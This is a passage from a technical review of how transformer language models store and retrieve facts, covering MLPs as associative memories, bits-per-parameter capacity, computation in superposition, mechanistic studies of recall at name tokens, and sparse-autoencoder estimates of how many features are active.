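Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, explain shared storage through a much older type of memory. A Hebbian memory is a single table of weights, made by multiplying each fact's key vector by its value vector and adding up all the products. When it receives the key kᵢ, it returns

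Σ vⱼ (kⱼ · kᵢ),

where the sum runs over all stored facts j. The term for fact i itself is the answer, and the others are interference, which Garcia and colleagues call cross-talk. This is interference between facts in the weights, and it occurs even if the residual stream contains only one key.

The linear version fails on the four people whose names combine two first names and two surnames. If each key is the sum of two perpendicular name directions, scaled to length one, it overlaps by ½ with the key of anyone who shares one of the names. For Michael Jordan, basketball scores 1 from his own fact and 0 from Ines Kowal's. Swimming scores ½ from Michael Kowal's fact and ½ from Ines Jordan's, so the two sports tie.

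Squaring the overlaps breaks the tie, because swimming then gets ¼ + ¼ = ½. A gated MLP can do this with random weights. If each neuron multiplies two random readings of its input, the overlap between the neuron patterns for two inputs is, on average, the square of the overlap between the inputs.

With n neurons, and with keys and values in random directions, Garcia and colleagues show that the correct answer leads every other one by at least

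1 − C √(F log F / (nd)),

where C is a constant. The lead stays positive as long as the number of weights, which is proportional to nd, is large enough compared with F log F. They also prove that nearly any MLP can be rewritten exactly as a Hebbian memory whose overlaps depend on its neurons. That is true whether or not the MLP stores facts well, so it is no evidence that training finds their construction.

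Inside a transformer, attention passes the MLP an imperfect version of the key, and Garcia and colleagues found that the error grew with the number of irrelevant tokens in the text. As a result, MLPs that stored every fact correctly on their own still gave wrong answers in a transformer until their leads were well above zero.

### Swapping in a new set of facts

Dugan and colleagues tested whether a transformer can learn to look facts up in an MLP without memorizing them elsewhere. They put an MLP that already stored a set of facts into a one-layer transformer, froze the MLP and trained the rest of the network. The transformer read a key hidden among meaningless tokens and had to produce the matching value. They then replaced the MLP with one that stored different facts, without further training. The transformer gave the new answers more than 99% of the time, so it must have learned a general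 way of retrieving facts from the MLP.

This required several changes to the usual architecture. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, their blog post about the work, Dugan and colleagues explain that they removed the residual connections to force information through the MLP and fixed some of the attention weights so that attention could not store facts. Because ordinary transformers rely on the running sum that residual connections create, the result does not show that their MLPs can be exchanged in the same way.

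A second test used invented sentences about books and their authors. Swapping the MLP again changed the answers with more than 99% accuracy, and the prediction loss on other words rose by less than about 3%. Garcia and colleagues later used swapping to change 10% of the facts in a similar one-layer model. On a score that combines correct edits, unaffected other facts and correct answers to reworded prompts, swapping reached 0.999, while AlphaEdit, the best existing editing method they tested, reached 0.550. Swapping has an advantage in this comparison because it uses a new MLP built from the complete list of facts, and no such list exists for a pretrained language model.

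### Memorization with weights set by hand

Another way to test an explanation of fact storage is to write the weights by hand and see whether they store as much as trained ones. Experiments in 2026 did this with small networks that had to map pairs of input tokens to random labels. The labels followed no pattern, so the networks could only memorize them.

The experimenters first trained many versions of a one-layer transformer to find out which parts mattered. Adding an MLP increased the number of facts the model stored by 60% to 373%, more than any other change, though it also added weights. Learned attention was no better than adding the two tokens' vectors. In larger versions, the number of facts stored grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

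Their hand-coded MLP assigns each label a set of neurons, and these sets overlap because there are too few neurons to give every label a separate set. For each fact, the input weights keep all of the correct label's neurons at zero. Each neuron that fires lowers the score of every label whose set includes it. The correct label therefore always scores zero, and a wrong label scores below zero if at least one of its neurons fires.

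When 90% accuracy was enough, trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts as hand-coded ones, but the hand-coded networks' capacity grew almost as fast with size. When every answer had to be correct, the hand-coded networks fell further behind as size increased. With hand-coded input weights and trained output weights, the gap was about 3.5-fold. The trained networks also seemed to identify labels by which neurons were active, while the hand-coded ones used silent neurons, so similar growth in capacity is weak evidence that two networks store facts the same way.

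### Bits per parameter

Researchers have measured how much information a whole model can store by training it on data that contains a known amount. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with their synthetic biographies in *Physics of Language Models*. They chose every attribute at random, so the number of possible values determines how much information a biography contains. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of data, gives a figure of about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

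Models that saw each fact 1,000 times during training stored about two bits per parameter, or the facts about one person for every 24 parameters. With only 100 exposures, they stored about one bit per parameter, according to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026). Rounding each trained weight to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that even models without MLP layers stored close to two bits per parameter. Attention weights can therefore store facts too, so a model's total capacity can't simply be assigned to its MLPs. They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP into many smaller ones and use only a few of them for each token. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity was lower by a factor of only 1.3 than that of an ordinary model with the same total number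 of parameters.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of random tokens instead. A model that has memorized such a sequence assigns it a high probability, so encoding the sequence takes fewer bits. The total number of bits saved across the dataset is the amount the model has stored. Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset until this total stopped growing.

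Models with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the precision added only about a third of a bit per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage.

Later measurements vary more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the design of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter in small transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. An adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. The largest dataset gave the highest reading, so the adapter may not have been full.

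| Measurement | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Physics of Language Models*, 1,000 exposures | invented biographies | about 2 |
| The same, 100 exposures | invented biographies | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | random token sequences | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | random token sequences | 3.83 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |
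| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | random token sequences, in an adapter | at least 2.00 |

The number of bits per parameter depends on the data, the training and the model. The more consistent finding is that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. These experiments fill the weights with as much random information as possible. A model trained on ordinary text also needs weights for grammar, style and reasoning, and sees many facts far fewer than 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model with about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

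### Stored bits and bits in one vector

A model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits at two bits per parameter, or almost 29 billion at 3.6, the overall estimate of Morris and colleagues. A residual stream vector of 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision has 65,536 bits, so the weights can store about 240,000 to 440,000 times as much as one vector can hold. If the model has 32 layers, the vectors after all of them total only about 2.1 million bits per token position.

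This doesn't mean that the vector is overfull, because the model retrieves only a tiny part of what it has stored.

The measured capacity suggests that neurons store facts jointly. In a plain MLP of width 4,096, each neuron has 8,192 weights. At two bits per weight, a neuron could store about 16,400 bits, or almost 2,500 facts with 100 possible values each. A neuron that responded to just one person and wrote all 20 of that person's attributes would store only 20 facts. An MLP anywhere near the measured capacity therefore can't use a separate neuron for each fact, or even for each person.

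### Computing more features than there are neurons

When a model retrieves "basketball" from "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport", it computes a new feature from a conjunction of existing ones. Computing more new features this way than there are neurons is called computation in superposition, and language models probably use it mainly to memorize facts.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that computes the AND of every pair of binary (0 or 1) input features. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which subtracts 1 from the sum of the two features and applies a ReLU. With 10,000 input features, this takes about 50 million neurons.

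Their design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. To read off the AND of two features, one averages all the neurons connected to both. With 10,000 neurons and each feature connected to 5% of them, a typical pair shares 25. If only the two features in a pair are active, all 25 neurons output 1. If only one of the pair is active, along with two features from outside it, each of the 25 fires only if it is also connected to an outside feature. The average is then about 0.1, which is easy to tell from 1. This lets 10,000 neurons represent nearly all 50 million ANDs, as long as very few features are active at once.

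For a fixed load k and a fixed error, Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons only has to grow like the eighth power of log m. But Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. If the input features are in superposition, the proven width is of order √m, up to logarithmic factors.

The number of facts a small MLP can store is still limited. The network computes the same ANDs whatever the facts are. To use one of them, the next layer needs a readout vector for that pair, and to connect it to "basketball" rather than "swimming", it needs weights that specify the answer. The fact is stored in those weights, and the limit of F log F applies to them.

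### About d² computed features, exponentially many represented

Adler and Shavit (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues review, turned this counting argument into a limit on computation. They considered a network that must be able to compute any chosen list of N ANDs, in any order, depending on how its weights are set. The N outputs have N! possible orders, and specifying one takes about N log₂ N bits. A network with a fixed number of layers has on the order of d² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then N can be at most of order

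d² / log d.

For a width of 4,096, d² is 16.8 million. Dividing by its base-2 logarithm, 24, gives about 700,000, before constants such as the number of layers and the bits per weight. The same width has room for about 10 billion nearly perpendicular directions, and that number grows exponentially with d rather than roughly as d². A model can't use most of these directions because it doesn't have enough weights to control when each one is written.

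The limit applies to networks whose weights can be set to compute any list. A particular list with a regular pattern may need far fewer weights, as the all-pairs design shows. Adding layers raises the total because each one adds about d² weights.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit. When at most two features are active, a width of order √N log N is enough to compute N chosen ANDs exactly, and one can connect such networks in sequence without errors building up. For a larger number of active features, k, the required width rises by a factor of order k × 2^k, times a logarithm. At the load of 21 in the invented example, k × 2^k is about 44 million, so the construction is impractical there.

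Errors are a more serious problem in the design of Hänni and colleagues, because each layer's output is only approximately right and small errors could grow exponentially over many layers. The design therefore includes a correction layer after each computing layer to move readings back toward 0 or 1. For a fixed load, a deep network of width d can then imitate a circuit with about d^1.5 logical operations per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. For a width of 4,096, d^1.5 is about 260,000.

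All these results assume features that are either on or off and loads that stay small as the network grows. Hänni and colleagues note that real features may take many values and that a significant fraction of them may not be sparse. The results also assume a linear readout with a small error on every input. The weaker condition that some threshold separates "on" from "off" isn't enough, because it can hold for two features even when no MLP layer can make their AND separable in the same way.

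### Evidence from trained networks

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. Experiments with small networks have given mixed results. In one that Shi and colleagues review, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which seemed to show computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the setup had accidentally mixed the features in the target output, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

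Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a similar network without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it again handled half the features and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, the network handled all 100, with five to seven neurons per feature and 10 to 12 features per neuron. Transferring one feature's neuron pattern to another feature's neurons changed the output accordingly, so the network did use this shared code. But its outputs were about 19% too weak, and it only had to handle single features, not conjunctions.

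Finding a conjunction in a model's activations doesn't show that the model computes it for a purpose. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights makes the ANDs of all pairs of its input features readable by dot products, so a researcher could find "Michael and Jordan" in such a layer before any training. To show that a model relies on the conjunction, a researcher has to change it and observe the effect on the answer.

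The amount of storage measured in pretrained language models makes it likely that facts share neurons, but nobody has yet shown which storage scheme these models use. Garcia and colleagues analyzed only single-layer transformers, and they list pretrained models' MLPs and multi-step recall as problems for future work.

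## What the model loads when it reads a name

In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the tokens up to "Jordan" are enough for a model to identify the person, but the words that specify which fact is needed come later. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Jordan" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about his sport, his birthplace or his university.

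A model could load many attributes at the name, so that the relevant one is already there when the question comes. Or it could mark only who the person is and look up the attribute at a later position, after the question. In the invented example, the token for Ines Kowal has a load of 21 with the first method and 1 with the second. If models use the first method, they retrieve many facts that are irrelevant to the question, and it isn't quite right that facts stay in the weights until the model uses them.

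Loading facts early, at the name, takes no extra computation because the MLPs run at every token anyway. If the model waits until the final position, that position has to receive the name first and then have enough layers left for the lookup. But early loading can't cover everything the model knows about a famous subject. A model may know a thousand facts about the United States, and a load of 1,000 is too high for simple thresholds at a width of 4,096.

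### Attributes at the last token of a name

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) looked for a subject's attributes at the position of its name in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

To see what a vector in the middle of the network contains, they multiplied it by the table of weights that normally turns the last layer's vector into word probabilities, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. At the last token of "Joe Montana", the American football player, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They then measured the share of the 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose from layer to layer and reached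 nearly 50% at the last token of the name, much more than at other positions. Before any layer had processed GPT-2's token vectors, the share averaged only 19%, even for the token in each name with the highest share.

Most of the increase came from the early MLPs. Cancelling their output at the name's last token over ten consecutive layers lowered the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention lowered it by less than 30%.

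The method returns 50 tokens however many features are active, and several tokens, such as "NFL", "football" and "quarterback", might all come from one feature, so a share of 50% doesn't mean that 25 features are active. The method also misses any feature whose direction doesn't resemble that of an output word. In the GPT-2 cases where attention later delivered the correct answer to the final position as the top token, that answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the name's vector. It may have been weakly represented there, or it may have had a different direction that attention converted.

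Geva and colleagues also tested at which layers information from the name reaches the final position. They stopped the final token from attending to the name for several layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the question, cut it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. The final position therefore receives information from the question before information from the name. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer had the eventual answer as its top token. Blocking attention to the name reduced that figure to 30.2%.

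This doesn't prove that the early MLPs had already written the answer at the name. Each attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel with separate weights. Among the cases where attention delivered the answer, some head's weights mapped one of the name's tokens to the answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. Such a head could do part of the lookup itself while moving information to the final position.

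### Athletes' sports, with and without a question

*Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, looked more closely at one attribute, the sport an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 athletes for whom Pythia-2.8B, an open model, gave the correct sport (baseball, basketball or American football) a probability above 50%. Each prompt started with an example about Tiger Woods and golf, so the model had a hint about the question before it read the athlete's name.

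In the first two layers, attention moves information from the earlier tokens of the name to the last one. For a two-token name, the result is roughly the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 (counting from zero) then look up the sport. By layer 6, a linear readout gives the right sport for about 90% of the athletes. This readout is built from the weights of a head in layer 16 that carries the sport to the final position, so it reads a direction that the model uses.

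They then removed the hint and gave the model only the name, and the readout worked almost as well. When they also switched off attention from layer 2 onwards, so that only MLPs processed the combined name, the readout still reached 85% at layer 6 and up to 94% in later layers. This is good evidence that the model loads an athlete's sport whether or not the prompt requires it.

Sport is a favourable case, though, because texts often mention an athlete's sport first, and the sample included only athletes whose sport the model could identify. The model might not load less prominent attributes as readily.

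A smaller experiment covered nine facts about Michael Jordan. The Google DeepMind team took each neuron in layers 2 to 6, one at a time, and replaced its activation at the token "Jordan" with its average over all the athletes. They then recorded how much this changed the probability of each correct answer. Different facts depended on mostly different neurons. The only moderate correlation was between the year the NBA drafted him and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. So the model seems to look up these facts with different neurons, though at the same token.

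### Two failed explanations of the lookup

The team wanted to explain this lookup neuron by neuron, but they think they mostly failed. Their simplest hypothesis was that each neuron recognizes a set of full names and directly writes all the facts known about those people. If that were true, the same neurons would have mattered for all nine facts about Jordan, but they did not. The MLPs also depend on one another, since cutting the connections between them, especially those from layer 2, made the predictions worse.

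Another test measured how much more strongly neurons respond to a full name than their responses to its two halves would predict. For the typical athlete, only about 23% of this extra response arose in the neurons that feed the layer-16 head directly, so much of the combining must happen in earlier neurons.

The results did not fit the second hypothesis, which was that the early layers scramble each name into a vector nearly perpendicular to all others and later layers attach the facts. Scrambling would separate people who share a first name, whose vectors are similar at the start even though they may play different sports. If the early layers only scrambled, a linear readout of the sport should work no better in them than at the start and then improve sharply in the later layers, but it improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown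 ones, even in layer 1, so the early layers already process known names differently.

A weaker version of this hypothesis may still be right. The MLPs reduced the similarity between names that share a part, and they reduced it more than MLPs with shuffled weights did. The team also found a neuron in layer 5 that, among the athletes, responds mainly to baseball players. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's prediction loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to apparently unrelated text on Wikipedia, and most of the lookup had no such simple explanation.

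### The answer as a sum of partial contributions

An attention head's output at position t is a weighted sum over the positions it reads:

Σ αₜⱼ W hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the vector at position j, αₜⱼ is the proportion that the head takes from it, and W is a fixed table of weights for that head. Because this is a sum, it's possible to calculate how much each source token adds to the score of each possible next word. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, did this for Pythia-2.8B on 106 prompts about ten kinds of fact.

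They found that attention heads and MLPs each contribute part of the answer. Some heads read mainly the name and raise the scores of its attributes. Others read mainly the question and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as countries, largely regardless of the name. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the final position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type. Heads that read the name supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, heads that read the question 24%, mixed heads 27% and the MLPs 30%.

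For example, given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one mixed head used the words of the question to add 1.08 to the score of "games" and 1.03 to that of "basketball". It used the name to add 0.40 to "basketball", more than to any other word. The totals were 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games", so the name put "basketball" ahead.

The heads that read the name are not very selective either. When the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score for "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which the question clearly changed how much such a head read from the name, all of them involving countries, so irrelevant attributes also reach the final position. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. The right answer ranks first because both sets of heads raise its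 score, though neither set singles it out alone.

The boundaries between these types of head are somewhat arbitrary, and the prompts covered only simple facts like sports and countries. The larger Pythia-6.9B already worked differently, with some heads raising the score of "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only the question's words. Attention had first copied information from the name to those words. When the experimenters blocked this copying, one such head raised the scores of the same sports for every player.

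### Tests on newer models

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. They froze the name's vector after a given layer, so that all later layers received the same vector at that position, and looked for the earliest layer at which they could freeze it and still get a correct answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

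The name needs little processing, then, but this doesn't show that its vector contains the answer by that layer. If the vector only identified Angela Merkel, the model could still copy her identity to a later position and look up her mother tongue there.

Most of these prompts had the form "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the question before the name, so the model could have loaded only the relevant attribute. A few had the reverse order, "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is". If loading were selective when the question comes first, the two orders might produce quite different results. Hochman and colleagues found no strong trend, except that LLaMA finished processing the name somewhat later in one order, but they had few reversed prompts. They also didn't count how many other attributes loaded in either order.

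The layers involved varied from fact to fact. Paths to the answer skipped at least one layer in 33% of LLaMA's cases and 79% of Qwen's. For about 80% of facts in both models, a different set of layers, usually a deeper one, could also lead to the answer. These alternatives appeared only when the experimenters interfered with the models, so the models may not normally use them.

The importance of MLPs varies by model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT models but found that attention mattered more in Qwen models. This fits the finding that models without MLPs can also store facts.

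Evidence also suggests that reading a name doesn't make every known fact about it usable. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) took related facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while reasoning and gave them back to the model with the question. Even with reasoning turned off, the model recalled the answer more often with these facts than with dummy versions of the text. If the name had already loaded the answer in an easily extracted form, the facts should have helped less. But they may have helped with extraction more than with loading.

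### Readable information and information in use

A probe (a readout that researchers train on a model's vectors) can find information that has no effect on the output. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested for this at the last input token of questions like "Which continent is Kenya located in?" They took the difference between the vectors for two countries, such as Kenya and China, and removed the parts that their measurements linked to the continents. This left a direction that distinguished the two countries. They then reversed the vector's position along this direction, as if the question had been about the other country, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

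In Qwen-2.5-3B, the country was readable in earlier layers than those where reversing the direction had a detectable effect. Reversing it in somewhat later layers changed both the model's preference between the two continents and the information about continents in subsequent layers, even though the name in the prompt remained "Kenya". This suggests that the final position helps determine which fact the model retrieves, rather than just receiving a finished answer from the name. But the direction may also have carried some information about continents that the measurements missed. In a related test with two countries in each prompt, Llama had no sustained range of layers where such changes worked, so the result may not be general.

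Failure to decode something is also weak evidence that it is absent. Hochman and colleagues tried to make their models write out the full name from its vector at each layer on the path to the answer. This worked for 13% of names in LLaMA and 9% in Qwen, although the models had answered every prompt correctly. The vectors must have contained enough information to identify the right fact, but in a form that the decoding method usually couldn't turn back into a name.

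Removing a component can instead understate its role in normal operation, because other components may compensate and preserve the answer. Chughtai and colleagues tried to avoid this by removing only each group's direct contribution to the output scores. The prediction loss rose in every case, by 11% to 714% depending on the group and the kind of fact.

### One load per token position

In a text that mentions both Ines Kowal and Michael Jordan, the model holds each name's attributes in a separate vector, so the two sets don't interfere and the model can match each person to the right sport.

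The final position receives only what attention copies to it. In a layer with 40 heads and a width of 4,000, each head can typically pass on only 100 dimensions, a small part of the name's vector. A model that has loaded 20 attributes of Ines Kowal at her name may need only one or two of them at the end of the question. Early loading therefore raises the load much more at the name than at the final position, although irrelevant attributes like "Paris" add some load at both.

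Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, measured how much of the information about the type of fact comes from the name's position. They trained probes to distinguish five relations, such as "child of", using what attention delivered just before the model wrote the second name in a sentence. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probes were right 91% of the time when given the contributions of all tokens, and 65% of the time when given only the contribution of the first name's last token. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The name's position therefore supplied some of the information, and other positions supplied much of the rest. The model may not use the same information as the probes.

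Later positions can also read a name at several depths, since attention in each layer reads that layer's vectors. Hochman and colleagues gave all later layers the vector that was supposed to be enough to produce the answer, but replaced the name's vectors in earlier layers with those from a different person's name. LLaMA then failed on 45% of prompts and Qwen on 56%, so in those cases the earlier vectors had mattered too.

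The Google DeepMind team cut texts down to their last five tokens and compared the resulting vectors with those from the full text. The vectors were much more similar in early layers than in later ones, and most of the change came before layer 10. Early layers thus work mainly on nearby words, such as the parts of a name, and later layers gradually add wider context. The vectors for punctuation and common words depended more on distant text, even after the first layer. The team suggests that a comma's vector may hold a summary of the clause before it. Each vector helps predict the next token, but it can also store information used only at later positions.

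The limits on reading features apply to each vector separately, so a long text can have far more active features in total than one vector could carry. The number of active features may also be quite different at a comma, the first half of a name and the last token of a famous name, so an average over tokens can hide the highest counts.

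## How many features are active at one layer and token

The capacity formulas depend on m, the number of feature directions that can appear at a layer, and k, the number active at one token. Neither can be read directly off a model, and most estimates of both come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An error in k matters more, because the required width grows much faster with k than with m. Both estimates depend partly on choices the experimenter makes before training.

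### Two numbers from one SAE

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes a residual stream vector h and computes a strength for each latent, a learned unit that stands for a candidate feature. The strength of latent i is

fᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · h + bᵢ),

where uᵢ is a learned readout vector and bᵢ a learned constant. The decoder has a direction vᵢ of length one for each latent, and it rebuilds the vector as

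ĥ = c + Σ fᵢvᵢ,

where c is the same for every input. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

as small as possible on average. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total strength of the latents, so after training most of them are at zero on any given token.

The number of latents is then an estimate of m, and the average number with nonzero strength is an estimate of k. The experimenter picks the number of latents in advance, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Some latents never activate after training, and these dead latents don't count towards m.

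### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the vectors. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live ones.

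The estimate of m rose about twelvefold from the smallest SAE to the largest, while the estimate of k stayed below 300. In the largest SAE, at most one live latent in 40,000 was active at a time. Anthropic has not published the model's width, but even very large models have widths in the tens of thousands. If most of the 12 million live latents correspond to separate features, this layer has over a hundred times as many feature directions as dimensions.

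Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through the network. Only 7% of the latents were dead, which leaves about 15 million. They replaced the penalty on total strength with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK makes SAEs easier to train and compare, but it doesn't measure how many features are active in GPT-4, because the researchers choose k. Gao and colleagues used 32 in some comparisons and 128 in others.

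TopK also gives every token the same number of active latents, so it can't show whether a famous name activates more features than a comma. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation and would rather constrain only the average number of active latents per token.

### Open SAE suites

Several developers have since released SAEs for open models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) contains more than 400 of them, with over 30 million latents in total. This isn't an estimate of m, because the SAEs cover different layers and sublayers of several models, and many latents probably represent the same features. (Crosscoders, which train one dictionary on several layers, avoid some of this double counting.)

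*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs come in three sparsity settings, small, medium and big, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested all three. A user therefore chooses the number of active latents along with the layer. The example SAE in Google's model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, has "l0_small" in its name, and L0 is the usual term for the average number of active latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 latents, 30 to 60 of them active, for most purposes. Qwen fixed the number of active latents at 100 in its SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 48 layers and a width of 2,048.

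| Model | Latents in one SAE | Active per token | What sets the active count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest SAE | 34 million, 12 million live | fewer than 300 | penalty on total strength |
| GPT-4, largest SAE | 16 million, 15 million live | the same k on every token | TopK |
| Gemma 3, recommended SAEs | 262,000 | 30 to 60 | the medium sparsity setting |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 131,072 | 100 | TopK |

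Differences between the rows are weak evidence about the models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that raw active counts aren't comparable between dictionaries of different sizes, and also reports the share of latents that are active. Interference, though, depends on the count rather than the share.

### Whether there is a right active count

An experimenter can set an SAE's average number of active latents to 30 or 300, but the wrong number can make it learn the wrong directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this on artificial vectors built from 50 known, perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active per vector. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned the correct directions. With 5, every latent was a mixture of several features. With 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

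Mixing happens at low counts because it reduces the reconstruction error. When 11 features are present and only 5 latents can be active, a latent that mixes features that often occur together represents part of several at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with exactly the right directions and limited it to 5 active latents. Its error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions. Researchers often choose between SAEs by comparing their reconstruction errors at the same active count, which here would have led them to reject the correct SAE.

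Latents that share ingredients also overlap more. In the artificial data, the average overlap between latents was lowest when the active count was right, so measuring overlap may help find the right count in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the overlap rose sharply once the active count fell below about 200. Known concepts were also easiest to detect from a few latents around that count. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so by this test their counts are too low.

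The method is better at ruling out low counts than at finding the exact one. In one Gemma layer, the overlap barely changed across a wide range of higher counts. In another, it was lowest at around 200 for one type of SAE and between 250 and 300 for another. At a count of 750, some latents seemed to become purer and others more mixed, so a single setting can be too low for some features and too high for others. Shi and colleagues also describe later tests on artificial data in which the most accurate directions and the most accurate pattern of activity came from different counts.

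Still, 200 active features is a high load for a small model. Llama-3.2-1b has a width of 2,048, so 200 equally strong features in random directions would cause a typical noise of 0.31. With 32,768 possible features, a threshold of 0.5 would give about 1,800 false alarms. If the estimate is roughly right, the features must differ a lot in strength, their directions must be much better arranged than random ones, or later layers must tolerate many errors.

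### Measuring sparsity without counting

A plain count treats a barely active latent the same as a strong one. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) looked for a measure less sensitive to weak activity. They also decomposed vectors into sparse sums of directions, but instead of counting the active features, they divided the average total strength by the average largest strength. For a vector with one feature at strength 10, two at 5 and twenty at 0.1, the count is 23, while their measure gives 22 / 10 = 2.2. The two measures agree when all active features have the same strength.

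A second version adds a penalty for whatever the decomposition fails to reconstruct. On artificial data, both versions were close to the true number of active features when their values were below 20, while the plain count was too high. Both versions levelled off above 20, so they can't be used to distinguish 50 active features from 200. They may also be less accurate when there are far more features than dimensions, the case that matters most here.

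Deng and colleagues applied the second version to the token vectors that several small models, including some from the BERT and GPT-2 families, look up before the first layer. The values fell within the range where this version is accurate, so these vectors seem to combine fewer than about 20 features of full strength. They then applied it across the layers of four small BERT models and found that the vectors were sparsest in the first and last layers.

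This fits the idea that a model adds features in the early layers and needs fewer of them just before its output. But a lookup vector depends only on the token, not its context, so its load is a poor guide to the load in the middle layers of a large model. SAEs remain the main source of estimates for those layers.

### Features in the unexplained variance

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and some of that may come from features without a latent. The weaker these features are, the more of them it would take to explain the same variance, because a feature's contribution grows with the square of its strength. Suppose that 300 independent, equally strong features account for 65% of the variance. The other 35% could come from about 160 more features of the same strength, or from about 1,450 features a third as strong. The total number of active features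 could be about 460 in the first case and 1,750 in the second.

The effect on interference is much less uncertain. Noise depends on the sum of squared strengths, which is the same in both cases, so if the features' directions are random, the missing features would raise the typical noise by 24% either way. The weak features would be much harder to read, though, because the noise is larger relative to their strength.

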